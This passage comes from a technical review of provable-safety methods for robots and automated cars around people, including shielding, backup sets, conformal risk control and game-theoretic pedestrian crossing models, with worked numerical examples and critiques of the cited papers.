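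If the scores were 0.5 for vegetables, 0.4 for orange things and 0.1 for toys, a threshold of 0.3 would leave two bins, and the robot would ask for help. A threshold of 0.45 would leave only the vegetable bin, and the robot would put the carrot there. To choose the threshold, Lidard and colleagues run each candidate on a small set of recorded interactions and keep those for which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the user's limit. With high probability, the risk then stays within that limit in new situations of the same kind. They report that their robot asked for 5–30% less help than the methods they compared it with.

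This guarantee depends heavily on the human's answer. It assumes that the human cooperates and reveals their true intent, and that there is time to ask. These assumptions are reasonable at a sorting table, but a self-driving car halfway through a merge has no time to ask the other driver what they want.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, deal with moving people, where the robot has to act without asking. They define $h$ as the squared distance between robot and human, minus the square of a one-metre safety radius, so $h$ is negative when the two are too close. Apart from a small correction for working in time steps, the robot must keep the *barrier value*

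$$B = \dot h + h$$

from falling below zero, where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The robot may approach the human, but it has to approach more slowly as $h$ gets smaller.

Since $\dot h$ depends on what the human does next, the robot can only compute a predicted value $\hat B$. It therefore requires $\hat B$ to exceed a safety margin $\lambda$. *Conformal risk control*, an extension of conformal prediction, chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average of

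$$L(\lambda) = \max\{0,\; |B - \hat B| - \lambda\}$$

stays below a chosen level $\alpha$ on simulated interactions. Successive moments of one interaction are not exchangeable, so they weight some of the data less and add a term $\beta$ for the mismatch that remains. They acknowledge that $\beta$ is difficult to compute.

The error can be small on average but occasionally large, so the proof adds a second margin $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the error exceeds $\lambda + \varepsilon$ is at most $(\alpha + \beta)/\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = (\alpha+\beta)/\gamma$ makes this chance at most $\gamma$, so the robot is safe over the next time step with probability at least $1 - \gamma$.

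In their experiments, Gonzales and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and relate this to $\gamma = 0.99$, but by their own theorem, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%. They presumably mean $\gamma = 0.01$. In that case, $\varepsilon$ is 1 even if $\beta$ is zero. This is a large margin, since $B$ is only about 1.25 for a robot and a person standing still 1.5 metres apart. The controller they describe for the experiments appears to use $\lambda$ without $\varepsilon$.

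They compared a fixed $\lambda$ with one that a small neural network adjusts to the situation. They tested both in 100 simulated head-on encounters and 500 simulated runs through crowds, with pedestrians modelled on real recordings.

| Controller | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for prediction error | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
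| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gives the best balance, and in crowds it is also safer than the more cautious fixed margin, possibly because a robot that hangs back in a crowd spends longer in people's way. But the adjusted controller still collided, and Gonzales and colleagues say it falls slightly short of the intended 99% because the network estimates the margin imperfectly. They also expect the method to perform worse if people behave differently from those in the recordings, which contained pedestrians but no robot.

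Even if the 99% held exactly, it would apply to each step separately. A head-on encounter lasted 80 steps, and if the steps were independent, a 1% risk at each would leave a 45% chance of completing all of them safely.

A robot can also predict only the actions its designers included. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) note that most earlier work chose the human action set empirically. Their set for a pedestrian has 25 velocities, with five values in each of two directions. In the main simulation, half of the probability is spread evenly over these, so the robot gives each action at least a 2% chance. They write that the set lets the pedestrian stop, walk or run and captures almost everything people do. However, its top speed is about 1.4 metres per second, which is slower than the walking speed in the factory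 standard, so the robot gives zero probability to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

### Leaving other people room to stop

A robot arm that stops before a worker reaches it has *passive safety*, meaning a collision can happen only if someone runs into the robot after it has stopped. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, proves this property for a broad class of robot controllers with few assumptions about people. The guarantee is weak, because a delivery robot that rolls into a cycle lane and stops half a metre in front of a cyclist still satisfies it.

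*Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to stop early enough for others to stop. If a person approaches at speed $v_h$, takes at most $\tau$ seconds to react and brakes at a rate of at least $b$, the robot must come to rest at least

$$v_h\tau + \frac{v_h^2}{2b}$$

away from them. For a cyclist at 5 metres per second who reacts within one second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, this is 10 metres. The robot is more considerate, but its designer now needs two facts about the cyclist that passive safety did not require. Both describe the least the cyclist will do to avoid a crash.

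### The human backup set

Inala and colleagues build their whole model of the human on an assumption of this kind. As long as the human has a plan that is safe against the robot actions they expect, they may follow it, whether it involves speeding up, changing lanes or turning, and the robot's designer doesn't need to know which. Only when no safe plan is left must the human choose an action from the *human backup set* $U_H^0$. In the notation of the previous section,

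$$\text{if } \max_{\vec u_H} J_H(\vec u_H) = -\infty, \text{ then the human takes some } u_H \in U_H^0.$$

In their driving tests, the set contains every combination of braking between 0.5 and 1 unit and steering up to 18 degrees to either side. The robot does not have to predict which combination the human will choose. RSS requires a designer to specify what the automated car may do in each kind of situation, and Inala and colleagues point out that its rules formally cover only a limited number of these.

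A larger backup set is more cautious, because the robot must be able to reach safety whichever action in the set the human takes. Suppose an automated car merges ahead of a driver, with both travelling at 10 metres per second. If the car then has to stop by braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If the driver starts braking at the same moment, the gap the car needs depends on the weakest braking in the set.

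| Weakest braking in the set (m/s²) | Driver's longest stopping distance | Gap needed for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 m | almost none |
| 1 | 50 m | 25 m |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 75 m |

A driver who brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop. They would hit a robot car that had assumed braking of at least 1 metre per second squared, but would stop in time if it had assumed at least 0.5. Allowing for weaker braking therefore protects the robot against more drivers, but rules out merges where the gap is too short. The cautious choice here is a larger set of human actions, whereas for $\hat{U}_R$, the set of robot actions that the human expects, it is a smaller set.

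The backup set can include only actions that keep the human's car at rest, because the guarantee starts with both cars stopped. Braking meets this condition, but pressing the accelerator could move the car. If the set includes accelerating, there is no permitted starting state, so the theorem doesn't cover any situation. A designer who wants to allow for a driver who panics and hits the wrong pedal needs a different kind of proof.

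The definition also doesn't help a designer decide how weakly people brake in an emergency, and Inala and colleagues again recommend intuition. For their experiments, they tuned the set and the robot's backup action to let the robot drive as aggressively as possible while staying safe with simulated humans. When 18 real people drove against the robot using a keyboard, some of the runs were unsafe. Inala and colleagues suggest more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

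## A shield that guarantees safety if the human takes a backup action

After the designer has chosen a backup action for the robot car and a backup set for the human, the car must still decide many times a second whether its next move is safe. Inala and colleagues add a shield to whatever controller drives the car. The shield is a program that either passes each action the controller proposes or replaces it with the backup action. They call the method *model predictive shielding modulo fault*.

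It adapts an earlier method for robots that work alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) pairs a learned policy, trained for a task, with a backup policy that keeps the robot safe when it starts from certain states. The shield predicts the next state under the learned policy and simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup policy would bring the robot to safety within a fixed number of steps, the robot may take the learned action. The safety proof depends only on the backup policy, so the learned policy can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same design for robots that must learn their dynamics from data.

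When a person is nearby, the shield also has to simulate the person. The human backup set tells it which human actions to include.

### Coming safely to rest

The simulation has to end somewhere the robot and human can stay forever. Inala and colleagues define a *safe equilibrium* as a state $x$ in the safe region that satisfies

$$x = f(x, u_R^0, u_H) \quad \text{for every } u_H \in U_H^0.$$

In some states, nothing changes if the robot takes its backup action and the human takes any action from the backup set. In the driving example, these are the states where both cars stand still without touching. This works because the simulated cars cannot reverse, so braking at rest has no effect. Their heading also changes at a rate proportional to speed, so turning the wheel at rest has no effect either.

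Let $x'$ be the state just after the robot has moved. Suppose the robot then repeats its backup action $u_R^0$ for $k$ steps while the human takes backup actions from $U_H^0$. If the two stay apart and end in a safe equilibrium whichever sequence of these actions the human takes, $x'$ is *recoverable*. The designer has to make $k$ large enough for the backup actions to reach an equilibrium. For example, a driver at 10 metres per second who brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs five seconds to stop, or 50 steps of a tenth of a second. With a smaller $k$, the shield would treat every state with such a driver as unrecoverable.

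Suppose a robot car is ahead of a human driver in a single lane, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The backup set contains every braking rate of at least 2 metres per second squared, so the driver stops within $10^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 25$ metres. If the robot's backup action is to brake at $b$, it stops in $10^2/2b$ metres. For any $b$ above 2, the driver may be the faster of the two until both have stopped, so the gap between them has to be at least

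$$25 - \frac{50}{b} \text{ metres.}$$

| Robot's backup braking (m/s²) | Room the robot needs ahead | Gap it needs behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 m | none |
| 3 | 16.7 m | 8.3 m |
| 8 | 6.25 m | 18.75 m |

The distances the robot needs ahead and behind always add up to 25 metres, the driver's longest stopping distance. A robot that brakes harder in its backup action can stop for something closer, but it needs that much more room behind. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead while the driver is 10 metres behind, no braking rate is safe for everyone, because the robot has 22 metres in total and needs 25.

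### One decision of the shield

The shield goes through the following steps each time the controller proposes an action.

1. It computes the state $x'$ that the proposed action would lead to, and starts with the set $X_0 = \{x'\}$.
2. It checks that every state in the current set $X_t$ is safe. If any is not, the proposed action fails the test.
3. It computes the next set, $X_{t+1} = F(X_t, \{u_R^0\}, U_H^0)$, which contains every state that could follow if the robot takes its backup action and the human takes any action from the backup set. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has looked $k$ steps ahead.
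4. It checks that every state in the last set, $X_k$, is a safe equilibrium. If so, the proposed action passes.
5. The robot carries out the proposed action if it passed and $u_R^0$ if it failed.

The shield works with sets of possible states because the human has infinitely many options. A driver at 10 metres per second who brakes at any rate between 2 and 8 metres per second squared will travel 6 to 9 metres in the next second and end it moving at 2 to 8 metres per second. A computer can store these two ranges, but it couldn't try every braking pattern that leads to them.

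The function $F$ may include states that the cars could never reach, but it must not leave out any that they could. If the set is too large, the shield rejects some safe actions, which slows the robot down but doesn't make it unsafe. For the driving tasks, Inala and colleagues use boxes that ignore the cars' headings. These are quick to compute, but they can make the shield reject many safe actions. If the shield ignored heading in the single-lane example, it would have to allow for the two cars driving towards each other, and the gap needed by a robot that brakes at 3 would rise from 8.3 metres to 41.7.

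Suppose the shield does have access to the heading, the robot's backup braking is 3 metres per second squared, the driver is 9 metres behind, and a time step lasts a tenth of a second. The table shows what happens to four proposed actions.

| Proposed action | Distance the robot covers before stopping | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 18.4 m | 6.7 m | passes |
| Hold speed | 17.7 m | 7.3 m | passes |
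| Brake at 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 8.3 m | passes |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 15.1 m | 9.9 m | fails, so the robot brakes at 3 |

In the last row, the shield makes the robot brake *less* hard than its controller commanded, the opposite of what many people would expect from a safety override. This is correct within the model, because the driver behind may brake at only 2 metres per second squared. But it would be bad if the controller was braking for something the shield's model leaves out, such as a dog.

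The shield also never tests the backup action $u_R^0$. If a proposed action fails the test, the robot takes $u_R^0$, even if $u_R^0$ would fail too. The proof therefore has to show that conditions at the previous step make this safe.

The algorithm printed in the 2021 paper, *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, contains a slip. Its test uses an action $u_R$ for the first predicted step, but $u_R$ is not an input to the test. The line makes sense in the undated manuscript, *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, where the test takes the proposed action as an input. In the 2021 paper, the shield has already applied that action when it computes $x'$, so a programmer who used the proposed action as $u_R$ would simulate it twice. With a driver 6 metres behind, the resulting shield would let the robot accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, because simulating two steps of acceleration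 would reduce the required gap from the correct 6.7 metres to 4.9. The theorem is unaffected because the formal definition of a recoverable state has the robot use $u_R^0$ throughout.

### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem states that if $F$ never leaves out a reachable state and the robot and human start in a safe equilibrium, then the shielded robot is safe modulo fault, whatever controller it uses.

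For a robot working alone, the safety proof uses two facts from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024): every recoverable state is safe, and the backup policy always leads from one recoverable state to another. The shield allows a different action only if that action also leads to a recoverable state, so the robot never leaves the recoverable states.

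A human can take the system out of the recoverable states without doing anything wrong. Suppose the driver 9 metres behind the robot decides to overtake and speeds up to 12 metres per second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, they would need 36 metres to stop. The robot's backup action stops it in 16.7 metres, so the gap would have to be at least 19.3 metres. It is only 9, so the state is no longer recoverable. But the driver is about to change lanes and has left enough room for the robot to brake gently, so nobody is in danger.

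Inala and colleagues describe the idea of the algorithm as keeping the current state recoverable, but the overtaking driver shows that it can't always do this. Their proof uses a weaker condition. Each time the human is about to move, at least one of two things is true. Either the human has a plan that is safe against every robot action they expect, or the state is recoverable. In symbols,

$$\max_{\vec u_H} J_H(\vec u_H) > -\infty \quad \text{or} \quad x' \in X_{\text{rec}},$$

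where $J_H$ is the worst-case value of a human plan and $X_{\text{rec}}$ is the set of recoverable states.

Suppose the human has a safe plan and takes its first action, so the next state is safe. The robot then moves. If its proposed action passes the test, the new state is recoverable. If the action fails, the robot takes $u_R^0$, which the human has allowed for, so the rest of the human's plan is still safe. Either way, the condition holds again, even if the shield could not predict what the human would do.

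If the human has no safe plan but the state is recoverable, then by assumption the human takes an action from the backup set. If the robot also takes its backup action, the two move one step further along a path that ends safely at rest, so the new state is recoverable too. Once they are at rest, the backup actions keep them there. The robot takes a different action only if that action passes the test, in which case the new state is also recoverable.

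The system starts in a safe equilibrium, where the robot's first move leads to a recoverable state whether or not its proposed action passes. The same condition then holds at every later step, which guarantees no collision. This argument would work from any recoverable state, which matters when automation takes over while the car is moving. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) states this more general guarantee for a robot without a human.

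In the proof, the robot relies on the human to expect its backup action while they have a safe plan, and to brake once they have none. The overtaking driver still has a safe plan. The robot can't find an action that passes the shield's test. Even accelerating at 4 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second would fail, because the test would still require a gap of about 17 metres. The robot therefore brakes at 3 metres per second squared while the faster car closes in from behind. This is safe if the driver has allowed for gentle braking. If not, the shield has made a dangerous situation worse by slowing the robot when speeding up would have helped.

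A shield that guards against the worst-case human doesn't need the human to have a plan. *SHARP* (2021) describes one whose robot policy keeps the state inside a safe set $\Omega$ even under the most harmful human action. No human can push the system out of $\Omega$, so the proof needs only one case. However, this shield permits far fewer situations. In the single-lane example, a worst-case driver could accelerate into the robot after it had stopped, so the robot couldn't rely on stopping.

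*SHARP* reduces this drawback by having the robot's planner account for the shield. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), such a planner predicts when the shield will intervene and avoids situations where an unlikely human action would trigger an abrupt override. Inala and colleagues' controller drives straight toward its goal, without planning for the shield, until the shield stops it.

### Why the backup set can't include accelerating

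If the backup set includes any acceleration, the theorem permits no starting state. The starting state must be an equilibrium, which rules out any state where either car is moving, and even the gentlest acceleration would move a stationary car.

The shield would also stop working in practice, because its last step checks that every state in $X_k$ is an equilibrium, and that check would always fail. The robot would reject every action its controller proposed, brake to a stop and never move again.

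If the set includes coasting (zero acceleration), states of rest remain equilibria, because a stationary car that coasts stays where it is. But the model has no friction, so a moving car that coasts never stops. No state with a moving human would then be recoverable, and the robot could start a manoeuvre only while the human's car was standing still. The weakest action in the set therefore has to brake hard enough to stop the human's car within $k$ steps.

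This excludes some sensible human behavior. A driver who is halfway across an intersection when a robot car approaches may be safest speeding up to clear it. The proof covers this driver as long as they have a plan that is safe against everything they expect, but not if they have no such plan left and accelerate in the hope of getting through.

Steering is different because it doesn't move a stationary car. The backup set in the experiments includes steering, but the robot must be safe whether or not the human steers while braking. This is consistent with the manuscript's statement that the robot should not expect the human to swerve to avoid an accident.

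A designer could replace states of rest with another set of states that the system never leaves under the backup actions. The original shielding method requires only such an *invariant set*, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* assumes that the designer already has one. If a driver might accelerate at any time, the set would have to consist of places that the driver cannot reach, such as a lay-by behind a barrier, and few roads always have such a place within the robot's reach.

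### Considering the brake and pressing it

The manuscript and the 2021 paper share most of their text and all of their main experiments, but they make different assumptions about a human in trouble. The manuscript assumes only that

$$U_H^0 \cap U_H \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that the human considers at least one action from the backup set. The 2021 paper assumes that the human *takes* an action from the set whenever they have no safe plan.

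The manuscript's assumption is too weak. For example, a robot car cuts in 10 metres ahead of a driver, with both travelling at 10 metres per second. The robot's backup action is to brake at 3 metres per second squared, which requires a gap of 8.3 metres, so the shield allows the cut-in. The driver considers braking at 2, holding speed and accelerating at 2. Braking at 2 belongs to the backup set, as the manuscript requires. But this driver thinks the robot might brake at 3 or at 8. If it brakes at 8, even a driver who brakes at once needs a gap of 18.75 metres.

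Every plan could therefore end in a crash when the robot does something the driver expects, so every plan is worth minus infinity. The driver in the model picks a plan with the highest value, but all the plans are tied, so the manuscript's assumptions allow the driver to accelerate. If the robot then brakes at 3, the cars collide two seconds later, even though the driver has satisfied every assumption.

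A finite penalty for crashing would break the tie, since braking would at least make a crash less likely or less severe. A payoff of minus infinity makes all crashes equally bad, including those that are only possible. This stops the driver from trading safety for speed while a safe plan exists, but once no plan is safe, the model cannot rank the driver's options.

The problem remains even if the human only has to choose some plan worth more than minus infinity, instead of the best one. The example has no such plan, so no driver could satisfy the assumption in that state, and the theorem would guarantee nothing there.

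The manuscript's assumption is enough if the human expects the robot to take only its backup action. In a recoverable state, a driver who keeps braking is safe against a robot that keeps taking its backup action, so the driver always has a plan worth more than minus infinity. The assumption fails only for a driver who expects other robot actions too, even though this driver is more careful. The 2021 paper states that a designer can always assume that the human expects fewer robot actions than they really do. This is true in that paper, where the driver has to brake in an emergency. It can be false under the manuscript's assumption, for example when the driver allows for hard braking.

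The two texts also differ on what the human sees. The manuscript calls the setting a Stackelberg game in which the robot acts first, but it defines the human's policy as a function of the state before either of them has moved. The formula for the human's plan also takes the minimum over the robot's first action as well as its later ones. It therefore isn't clear from the printed formulas that the human, though nominally the follower, can respond to what the robot has just done.

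In the 2021 paper, the robot and human take turns. The robot's action changes the state from $x_t$ to $x'_t$, and the human then chooses an action in $x'_t$, which makes the human a follower. This order also matters for the proof. If the robot does something unexpected, such as cutting in, the human's next plan has to start from the situation after the cut-in. Otherwise the human would carry out one more step of a plan made for an empty lane.

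Inala and colleagues consider it reasonable to model the human and robot as taking turns if the time steps are small. Smaller steps better approximate real cars, which move at the same time, but they also make the modeled human react unrealistically fast, since no real driver responds to each robot action within a tenth of a second.

Finally, the texts interpret the guarantee differently. According to the manuscript, if someone fails to take the expected evasive action and an accident follows, it is reasonable to consider them at fault. The 2021 paper keeps the phrase "safe modulo fault" but mostly describes the backup set as a belief about how people behave, which is the better description. In the example, the shield allows the robot to cut in 8.4 metres ahead of a driver. If the robot then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a driver who immediately brakes at 1.9 instead of the expected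 2 hits it at about 2 metres per second. By the manuscript's standard the driver is to blame, although the robot left them less than a second's distance and chose the braking rate they fell short of.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Inala and colleagues tested the shield on three simulated driving tasks in which the robot and a human compete to reach their goals. In "merge", their lanes join. In "cross", they approach an intersection at right angles. In "turn", the robot turns left across the path of a human who is driving straight. A run is unsafe if the rectangles that represent the two cars ever overlap.

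The experimenters compared three controllers. The aggressive controller ignores the human and heads for its goal as fast as possible, following hand-picked intermediate points on curved routes. The shielded controller is the aggressive controller with the shield added. The third is a more conventional planner that uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples possible action sequences and narrows the search towards the best ones. Its objective rewards progress and heavily penalises predicted collisions. It predicts the human's path by assuming that they will keep their present velocity.

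The shield's backup action was to brake at 1 unit without steering, and the weakest braking in the human backup set was 0.5 units. If both cars travel in line at speed $v$ with the robot in front, the driver may need a distance of $v^2$ to stop, while the robot needs $v^2/2$. The shield therefore requires a gap equal to the difference, $v^2/2$.

The results for simulated humans are averages over 100 runs. Eighteen people then controlled the human's car with the arrow keys, using up and down for acceleration and left and right for steering. Their instructions were to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to beat the robot to the goal.

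| Controller | Unsafe runs, simulated humans | Unsafe runs, real people | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | very common | frequent | shortest |
| Conventional planner | fewer, but not zero | fewest | longest |
| Aggressive with shield | none | some, slightly more than the planner | much shorter than the planner |

With simulated humans, the shield prevented every collision by a controller that otherwise crashed often, and it added only a little time. In the intersection task, for example, the robot crossed ahead of the human when it could get there first, relying on them to brake slightly. When the human was going to arrive first, the shield made the robot brake and let them through.

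The lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Inala and colleagues tuned the shield on simulated humans and accepted only settings that produced no collisions, so the runs were not an independent test. Even zero collisions in 100 new runs would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The simulated humans are also more dependable than a person who is looking elsewhere, because simulated forces push them away from the robot.

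The shielded robot had some unsafe runs with real people, yet both texts introduce these results with the claim that the method "ensures safety for real humans". The workshop version of the 2021 paper is more accurate when it calls the shielded robot "almost as safe" as the conventional planner. That planner has no proof of safety and uses a crude forecast of the human, but it was somewhat safer with the participants. It was also much slower, and a robot that keeps its distance has fewer chances to collide with anyone.

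If the program implements the algorithm correctly, these collisions mean that some participants did not behave as the theorem requires. Inala and colleagues do not report which assumption failed in which run. The keyboard may have contributed, because someone who taps the down arrow instead of holding it may brake more weakly on average than the backup set allows. The instruction to race the robot probably made people brake late. Drivers in real cars have better controls and more to lose, but they are more distracted than people in an experiment, so their collision rate could be higher or lower.

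The shield works with any controller, but Inala and colleagues tested it only with the one that ignores the human. Testing it with the conventional planner would have shown whether the shield prevents the collisions that planner still had, and how much it slows the robot.

More cautious settings might have prevented the collisions with real people, as Inala and colleagues suggest, but the robot would then need much more room to merge. If the weakest braking in the backup set were 0.25 units instead of 0.5, the driver might need a distance of $2v^2$ to stop, and the gap that the robot requires in front of the driver would triple from $v^2/2$ to $3v^2/2$.

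## When the human leads

A robot that responds to a human needs to assume less than one that leads. It only needs a safe response to each action the human might take, as the robot in the corridor had when it moved second, and does not have to know what the human wants. But it loses influence, and its payoff in the merge table from the first section falls from 3 to 1.

The robot must also be able to respond in time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 8.25 metres to stop. It can stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 9 metres ahead, but not 7 metres ahead.

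### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) make the pedestrian the first mover. The pedestrian enters the road or stays out, the car responds, and the solution works backwards from the car's response. Their pedestrian needs 2.67 seconds to cross. A car 25 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, arrives after 2.5 seconds if it holds its speed, before the pedestrian has finished crossing. If it brakes at just 1 metre per second squared, it arrives after 2.9 seconds, so a pedestrian who can count on the braking has time to cross.

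Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to analyze how city traffic changes when pedestrians can count on cars to yield. He explains the argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car has no such driver, and it obeys the law. If it can see far enough ahead to brake, pedestrians can cross whenever they like.

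Behaviour could change sharply, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose waiting delays a pedestrian by 5 seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then better on average if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 5 in a million. The pedestrian waits if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but this pedestrian and the next both step out if only one automated car in 10 million would.

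Millard-Ball therefore expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets over to pedestrians. His argument depends on people knowing which cars are automated, an assumption that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. The argument was also untested when he made it. In UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, he says that he wanted to step in front of an automated car but always saw them a bit too late.

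### Sequential chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned it into a series of decisions for a car and a pedestrian whose paths cross. The car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares from it. On each turn both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both lose time by going slowly, and both lose much more if they reach the crossing point together. The value of a position depends on the positions that can follow it:

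$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{bmatrix},$$

where the rows are the car's choices, the columns are the pedestrian's, and the value is what each side expects at the Nash equilibrium. A computer starts at the crossing point and works outwards.

Neither the human nor the robot leads at the start. If they are equally far from the point where their paths cross, each yields with some probability. The tie ends when one slows down and the other doesn't, and the one that kept going passes first.

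A simplified version can be solved by hand. Suppose yielding costs 1 second, a collision costs each side 100, and the two have a fixed number of decisions left. If they choose differently, the slower one yields and the game ends. If they choose the same, they go on to the next decision, and after the last one they collide. Let $v$ be what each expects to lose if the tie continues, and $q$ the chance that the other yields. Slowing down costs $qv + (1-q)$ on average, and going fast costs $(1-q)v$. Each side is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives

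$$q = \frac{v-1}{2v-1}.$$

| Decisions left | Chance that each side yields |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 1 | 50% |

Over all ten decisions, about one encounter in 200 ends in a collision. Fox and colleagues also found in their full model that when the players can signal only through their positions, optimal play for both must include some chance of a collision. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, present this as a solution to the frozen robot problem. A small chance that the car will not stop is a credible threat that makes some pedestrians give way.

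In the simplified game, making the threat doesn't improve the car's own score overall. The car goes first about half the time, which saves it half a second per encounter on average, but the risk of collision adds half a second to its expected loss. The total is 1 second, the same as if it always yielded.

A higher collision penalty makes collisions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With a penalty of a million seconds and enough decisions, the rate falls to about one in 2 million encounters, so a fleet with 2 million such encounters a day would still hit about one person a day.

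A collision is usually worse for the pedestrian than for the car, and published accounts differ on how this affects yielding. Camara and Fox write that the weaker party yields more often. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, write that the pedestrian's probabilities stay the same and the car yields less often. In the simplified game, raising the pedestrian's collision penalty to 10,000 also leaves the pedestrian's probabilities unchanged, but the car yields *more* often, 50% of the time instead of 22% with eight decisions left, because its probabilities have to keep the pedestrian indifferent between slowing and going. The effect of a higher penalty may therefore depend on how a model selects among equilibria, which is an unreliable basis for deciding how often a car should threaten someone.

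A car can also claim priority by using the shield from the previous section, which lets a robot go first while the human still has room to stop. The human can see that the car is going first and can avoid a collision by stopping, but a human who refuses to stop can still be hit.

### Tests with pedestrians and robotaxis

Fox's group first tested sequential chicken with people playing board games, then with people walking, and then in virtual reality. Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small car that used the model to choose its speed. To keep them safe, Soni and Fox limited the car to 0.2 metres per second and had participants place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the car. A passenger could cut the car's power at any moment.

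The pedestrian and the car were in conflict in 572 of 5,773 recorded observations, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, as the model predicts. Within the last metre they nearly always yielded, though the model predicts they would do so about half the time.

The best fit implied that pedestrians considered a collision only as bad as a 3-second delay. The car's program used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of coming too close, and that they trusted the passenger to stop the car. In the simplified game, a 3-second penalty would make one encounter in five end in a "collision", which is believable only if the word includes near misses. This fits the first explanation.

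The experiment had no condition in which the car always yielded, so it can't show whether the threat gets a car through a crowd faster. One result gives a little support to Millard-Ball's argument. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Camara and Fox also cite a questionnaire and a video analysis which suggest that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always stop.

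Companies face the same trade-off on the road. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick says the company has been trying to make its robotaxis "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists some of the behaviour the newspaper reported, including illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs.

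These reports show that excessive caution is a practical problem, but they don't show that pedestrians were exploiting it. A pedestrian named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. The car had let him go first, but it had become more assertive about how much room it left him.

The safety effect of the change is unclear. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles. The figure is the company's own, and it covers all its automated driving, so it doesn't isolate this effect.

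### Estimating the driver's role and changing it

When two cars meet at an intersection without signals, either driver might go first. One family of controllers treats this as an unknown role. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, by He, Dong and Li, calls a driver who intends to proceed a leader and one who intends to yield a follower. The follower prepares for the worst the leader might do, and the leader plans around that cautious choice:

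$$\mathbf{u}_f^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_f} \min_{\mathbf{u}_l} R_f(x, \mathbf{u}_l, \mathbf{u}_f), \qquad \mathbf{u}_l^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_l} R_l(x, \mathbf{u}_l, \mathbf{u}_f^*).$$

Here, "leader" means the driver who crosses first and "follower" means the one who yields, which does not match the usual order of moves. The yielding driver chooses without seeing the other's plan, as a player who commits first must, while the proceeding driver responds to a prediction of that choice. If several choices are equally good for the follower, the leader assumes the follower will pick the one that is worst for the leader.

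The automated car estimates the other driver's role by predicting what each kind of driver would do next and comparing the predictions with what the driver does. Suppose a proceeding driver would now be travelling at 4.2 metres per second and a yielding one at 3.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two roles were equally likely at the start and the car measures 3.9, the probability that the driver is yielding rises to 73%. A second such measurement raises it to 88%.

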